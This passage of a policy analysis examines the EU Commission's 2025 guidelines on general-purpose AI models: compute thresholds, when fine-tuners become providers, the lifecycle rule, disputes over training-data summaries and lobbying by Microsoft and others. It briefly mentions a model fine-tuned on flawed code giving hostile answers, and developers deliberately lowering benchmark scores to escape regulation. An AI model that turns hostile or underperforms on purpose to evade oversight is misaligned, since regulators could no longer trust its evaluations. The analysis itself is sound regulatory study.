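Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short, structured check for major risks from a modification. A modifier could become a provider under either test. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the check, but fine-tuning on hate speech would fail. They would also apply the check to changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's documents. Their proposal covers many cases that the compute threshold misses, but it relies on modifiers to recognise the risk. A firm that fine-tuned a model on flawed code might expect worse code and never think to check for hostile answers to other questions.

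Another approach is to measure how the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, developed this idea in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would score the original and the modified model on four broad abilities, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and add up the differences:

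d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original model's scores and C₁′ to C₄′ are the modified model's. If the scores go from 3, 3, 4 and 2 to 3, 4, 4 and 4, the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A regulator would treat the model as new if the distance exceeded a limit that policymakers would set.

This measure would detect a broad gain in ability, but it could miss the model trained on flawed code, whose abilities may have changed much less than its inclination to do harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, which they leave for later work. They also describe comparing the two models' answers question by question, which detects narrower changes but gives results that depend heavily on which questions the tester picks.

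They accept that compute could serve as a cheaper substitute if experiments showed that it predicts changes in behaviour. The experiments would have to test each common modification method separately, because some methods achieve more than others with the same compute. The Commission cites no such experiments for the one-third figure, which rests on its "expectation" that a modification of this size will change a model significantly.

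The cost of behavioural tests may be a less serious objection than it sounds. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a full audit took minutes to hours of compute for the kinds of fine-tuning it examined. It also cautions that the results for one trained version of a model do not describe the next, so a firm that retrains regularly could not rely on a single test.

### The lifecycle rule

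The one-third test applies only to outsiders. In Section 2.2, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. It counts anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, as work on the same model, whether or not the model is already on the market. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that such work never creates a new model. The original developer could therefore add 200% to the original compute and still have the same model, even though an outside firm that added 40% would become a provider.

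The Commission chose this rule because developers continually change their models, for instance by merging versions or compressing them, and it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The rule means developers don't have to restart their documentation with every update. But providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's lifecycle, so testing it once at release is not enough.

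### Models from before August 2025

Models from before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In Section 5.3, the European Commission states that this extra time covers them "throughout their entire lifecycle". Together with the lifecycle rule, this can postpone the duties for products released well after the 2025 cutoff.

Suppose a developer released a model in June 2025 and further training gave it much stronger coding skills in November 2026. Under the Commission's reading it is still the same model, even if the developer sells it under a new name, so the developer can arguably wait until August 2027 to comply with the Act. A new large pre-training run would create a new model, and the duties would apply as soon as the developer released it. The Court of Justice could take a narrower view, since the Act refers only to models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" and does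 not specify how much they may change.

Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025 appears to have duties for its modification straight away, without the extra time. On this reading, the original provider could make a larger change to the same model in the same month and have no duties until 2027.

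Even after the deadline, providers of older models need not retrain them or remove the influence of particular training data ("unlearning") if this is impossible for actions they took in the past. The same applies if information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. Providers must clearly disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and their public summary of training content.

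### Disputes over which models are new

The lifecycle rule depends on facts that developers rarely publish. Outsiders can see a model's name and release date, but they usually can't tell which pre-training run it came from.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began to apply. The think tank Open Future campaigns for openness, and its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises OpenAI for publishing only a brief description of the training data instead of the required summary. It makes the same complaint about Google's Gemini 3 and several models from Mistral. The criticism assumes that these were new models. If GPT-5 came from the same pre-training run as a model OpenAI released before August 2025, its summary would not be due until 2027.

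OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. The summary also covers all later releases in the same lifecycle. It lists GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic training data but does not say whether GPT-5, or any version between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, counts as a new model.

Another dispute concerns GPT-5.6, which OpenAI offers in versions called Luna and Sol. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, found a summary for Luna but none for Sol. The group accepts that Sol might not need its own summary if Luna is its base model, unless the two differ significantly. It plans to treat such models as separate in future assessments, partly because it believes both carry systemic risk. This is stricter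 than the Commission's reading, under which even large differences do not create a new model if the same provider built both from one pre-training run.

Companies also group their models differently. Google published one summary for a whole model family, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family, and AIAL found that these often differed in important ways. AIAL's count of 20 missing summaries in August 2026 left out models that it thought had until 2027. A later count on its page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one. Both counts of missing summaries depend on AIAL's judgment about which models are separate and which are new. The AI Office can check by asking developers which pre-training run a model came from, but it has not published a decision on any of these models.

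## What did companies and campaigners ask for, what changed, and how was the result received?

The July 2025 guidelines are looser than the draft approach the AI Office published for comment in April. The Commission raised most of the thresholds and dropped a rule that would have given some fine-tuners safety duties. Microsoft had asked it to drop that rule, but the Commission rejected several of Microsoft's other requests.

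### The consultation

The consultation ran from 22 April 2025 to noon on 22 May. The European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) called for "practical experience". Respondents filled in a survey about a 20-page working document, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The survey asked whether training compute was the best available measure and whether 10^22 FLOP was a reasonable threshold for a general-purpose model. It also asked for examples of modifications that use little compute but change a model's systemic risk in ways its original developer could not have foreseen.

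The outside experts who advised the Commission belonged to a pool set up by its Joint Research Centre. The AI Office had planned to publish the guidelines in May or June, but they came out in July, so companies had less time to prepare than it had intended.

Several respondents published their own answers. These show what those organisations wanted, but there are too few to show how opinion divided overall.

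### From draft to final text

| Question | Consultation paper, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Above what compute is a model normally general-purpose? | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| How much compute makes an outside modifier a provider? | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk | A third of the original model's compute |
| Can the original provider's further training create a new model? | Yes, above the same fixed limits | No |
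| What if the original training and the modification together pass 10^25 FLOP? | The modifier has the safety duties | No rule |
| How large an error may a compute estimate contain? | 5% | 30% |
| Does optional paid support count as monetising an open model? | Yes | No |
| Does generating synthetic data count towards 10^25 FLOP? | Yes | Only if the data are not publicly accessible |
| May an open licence bar dangerous uses? | No | Yes, if the restriction is proportionate |

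The new limit for modifiers makes a large difference. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Under the consultation paper, the firm would have been presumed to be a provider. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the firm could now use up to fifty times as much compute before reaching the limit. The limit has also risen for the largest models. For Grok-3, it would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute and 46 times the fixed limit in the consultation paper.

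The original developer gained even more from the loosening of the lifecycle rule. Under the consultation paper, if it had used the same 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP to update its own model, the AI Office would have treated the result as a distinct model that needed its own documentation and training summary. A developer that updated an older model with that much compute after August 2025 would apparently also have lost the extra time to comply for the new version.

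The European Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP after removing non-commercial research models from its sample. It justifies the removal in a footnote to Section 2.1, calling these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The consultation paper had relied on only four models, with estimates of 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22, 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The two lowest estimates are below every estimate in the final sample, so those models must have been among the ones the Commission removed.

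A few changes, by contrast, extended or tightened the rules. The consultation paper presumed only models that generate text or images to be general-purpose, while the final criterion also covers speech and text-to-video. The paper suggested that a model trained only on computer code might escape the rules because it could do little else. The guidelines count code as text and no longer include that example. The consultation paper would also have let open-source developers require users' personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the guidelines allow this only for security.

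### The combined-compute rule

The rule on combined compute covered developers other than the original one who modify a model that does not yet carry systemic risk. If the original training and the modification together took more than 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have had the safety duties, provided it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the model for systemic risk, since the original developer had no duty to.

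In the earlier example, one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The consultation paper would have required the second firm to notify the Commission and assess the modified model's risks. The guidelines don't clearly require either firm to do so, because the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training and the original developer's total is still below 10^25 FLOP.

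The gap is fairly narrow when only one firm modifies the model. If O is the original compute, a modification that stays within a third of it can take the total above 10^25 only if:

O + O/3 > 10^25, so O > 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

If the original model is small enough, any single modification that takes total training compute past 10^25 FLOP also exceeds the one-third limit. But several firms modifying the model in turn could together take it past the threshold, even if each adds less than a third of the compute used to train the version it received.

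The Commission can designate the modified model as carrying systemic risk. But it would first have to discover the model without being notified of it, and then decide which firm is the provider.

The guidelines give no reason for dropping the rule. Microsoft had argued that it could burden a small firm for a trivial change, and a modification of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would indeed take a model trained with 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP over the 10^25 threshold. Microsoft also feared that firms would avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold. Both objections concern small modifications, so the Commission could have met them by setting a minimum size. By deleting the rule, it also exempted firms that make substantial changes to models just below the threshold.

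### Microsoft's requests

These arguments come from a three-page paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), lists Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the filer. Microsoft sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, a month after the consultation closed and a week before member states saw the draft guidelines on 30 June.

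| Microsoft's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Drop the combined-compute rule | The Commission dropped it |
| Stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data | Publicly accessible data no longer count, but private data do, including discarded samples |
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025 | The threshold stayed at 10^25 |
| Let companies use capability tests instead of compute thresholds | The Commission added no such option, but may use benchmarks later |
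| Treat only revenue from uses outside the open-source licence as monetisation | Optional paid services are allowed, but compulsory ones still count |
| Let a platform and a model developer agree by contract which of them is the provider | The guidelines contain no such option |

Microsoft accepted compute as a practical measure for now, but considered direct tests of a model's capabilities better. For modified models, it proposed comparing benchmark scores with those of the original model in areas such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and autonomous action. A modification would not count as significantly changing systemic risk if the new model scored no higher than the original in most of the relevant areas.

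This proposal would spare firms whose fine-tuning uses a lot of compute but adds little ability. However, a model could become much better at acting autonomously, get slightly worse at everything else, and still pass. A majority is a poor standard for systemic risk because a large gain in one area may be enough to cause harm.

Microsoft argued that developers rarely use all the synthetic data they generate and can't isolate the compute used for the part they keep. The Commission's rule avoids this problem by also counting the compute used to generate discarded data. It exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other material on the internet.

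Microsoft asked for a delegated act to raise the 10^25 threshold, which the guidelines could not do. Germany was pressing for a higher threshold by July, but there is no evidence that the paper was the reason.

Microsoft also wanted the Commission to confirm that standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache qualify for the exemption and that more restrictive ones do not. As examples of restrictive licences, it cited the one for Meta's Llama 4 and the RAIL licences, which prohibit certain harmful uses. The Commission named no licences, but it allowed proportionate safety restrictions, so some RAIL-type licences may qualify, contrary to Microsoft's request.

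### Banks, software firms and researchers

Banks mostly use models that other companies have trained, and they mainly wanted to avoid becoming providers. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) argued in *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules* (2025) that fine-tuning is a normal part of using a model. It said a firm should become a provider only if it significantly expands the range of tasks the model can do or the types of input and output it handles. AFME accepted 10^22 FLOP as a threshold for now, but did not accept compute as the only test of generality.

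AFME also complained that developers often refuse to disclose their training compute. The final rule for modifiers makes this a bigger problem in one respect, because a bank applying the one-third test needs the original developer's figure as well as its own, whereas a fixed limit would have required only its own. The fallback for unknown figures helps, and even the lower of its two limits, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is ten times the limit in the consultation paper.

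AFME also asked the Commission to confirm that a company does not place a model on the market by sharing it within its own corporate group. It cited the Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on EU product rules, under which making a product for one's own use does not count as placing it on the market. The Commission did not address corporate groups, and it treated some internal use as placing a model on the market, which is close to the opposite of what AFME wanted.

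The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, objected to relying on compute. BSA (2025) called the compute threshold "arbitrary" and warned that frequent revisions would make it hard for smaller companies to plan. It wanted the Commission to look at a model's core capabilities, and to treat modifiers as providers only if they significantly increase those capabilities and the associated risks. It argued that a company that adapts a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as the developer of a large public model. The Commission kept the compute threshold, but under the one-third test such a company is very unlikely to become a provider.

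FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, worried that the threshold would miss some models. In its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), it predicted that developers would design models to stay just below the threshold, for example through distillation. Asked in the survey for small modifications that change systemic risk, the institute cited fine-tuning a model for disinformation. The Commission had assumed in its consultation paper that no outside modification so far significantly changes systemic risk.

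One of the institute's examples is weak. It suggested that OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly has about 8 billion parameters, might fall below the threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and calculated that the model would need at least 400 billion training tokens to be covered. The usual formula gives about 210 billion. A commercial model of that size would almost certainly have been trained on more tokens than either figure, since one model in the consultation paper's sample has only 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens.

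FIZ Karlsruhe had a better argument for benchmarks, which the AI Office considered too immature for legal use. Developers already rely on benchmarks to advertise their models, so a developer that deliberately lowered its scores to escape regulation would also make its model look worse to customers. Benchmarks are therefore harder to manipulate than compute, which customers rarely see. But developers can choose which benchmarks to publish, so the Commission would have to prescribe a set and keep replacing the ones that models had mastered.

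The institute proposed two thresholds in case the Commission insisted on classifying models by compute. Models below the lower threshold would never be general-purpose, models above the upper one always would be, and regulators would weigh several factors, such as those in Annex XIII, for models in between. The Commission chose a single threshold with exceptions on both sides, which is simpler for small developers but gives them no level below which they are certain to be exempt.

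AI safety researchers had similar concerns about small modifications. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, urged readers to explain to the Commission how fine-tuning could create hidden risks even with moderate compute. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, and CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, also responded to the consultation.

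### How much influence did the submissions have?

Some of the changes match what respondents requested, but this does not show that the requests caused them. The Commission also heard from outside experts and member states, and it may have reached the same conclusions without lobbying. Raising the compute threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, for example, took many small models out of the rules, but AFME had accepted the lower figure, Microsoft's paper had not contested it, and BSA and FIZ Karlsruhe had objected to using compute at all.

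The deletion of the combined-compute rule is the clearest example of a change that a company requested and the European Commission made without explanation. The Commission gives reasons for several other changes, including the relative limit for modifiers and the lifecycle rule. It allows a 30% error in compute estimates because providers may have to make them before training is complete.

Other companies were campaigning in mid-2025 to delay the Act as a whole, but the duties for model providers began on schedule.

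### Reactions to the guidelines

Henna Virkkunen presented the guidelines as a source of "legal certainty" for everyone from start-ups to major developers, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). BSA had warned in May that the draft would create uncertainty. The final text addresses part of that complaint, because far fewer companies are now close enough to a threshold to worry about it.

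Lawyers were more reserved than Virkkunen. Slaughter and May credited the guidelines with "some clarity" in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge said the one-third test is hard to apply when the original model's compute is unknown. Orrick compared the draft with the final text and expected the guidelines to keep changing as technology develops.

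*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face's site, offered open-source developers practical help in working out which duties apply to them. Meta refused that summer to sign the Code of Practice, which is separate from the guidelines, but its refusal did not release it from the Act's duties.

Researchers have been most critical of the reliance on compute. Hacker and Holweg wanted a check on the consequences of a modification in addition to the one-third test, and in 2026 Qureshi and colleagues called for a revision that would cover specialised biological models. These critics want the Commission to cover risky models that its thresholds miss, whereas Microsoft and BSA mainly wanted it to exclude harmless ones. Both groups favour assessing a model's capabilities more directly, but they would probably disagree about where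 to set the limit.

By spring 2026, trade associations and campaigners were also arguing over how the Commission would enforce the rules. The Commission had drafted a regulation, announced in Section 5.2 of the guidelines, on how it would evaluate models and conduct proceedings that could lead to fines. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, called for "significant improvements" to the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the Commission's initiative in Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).
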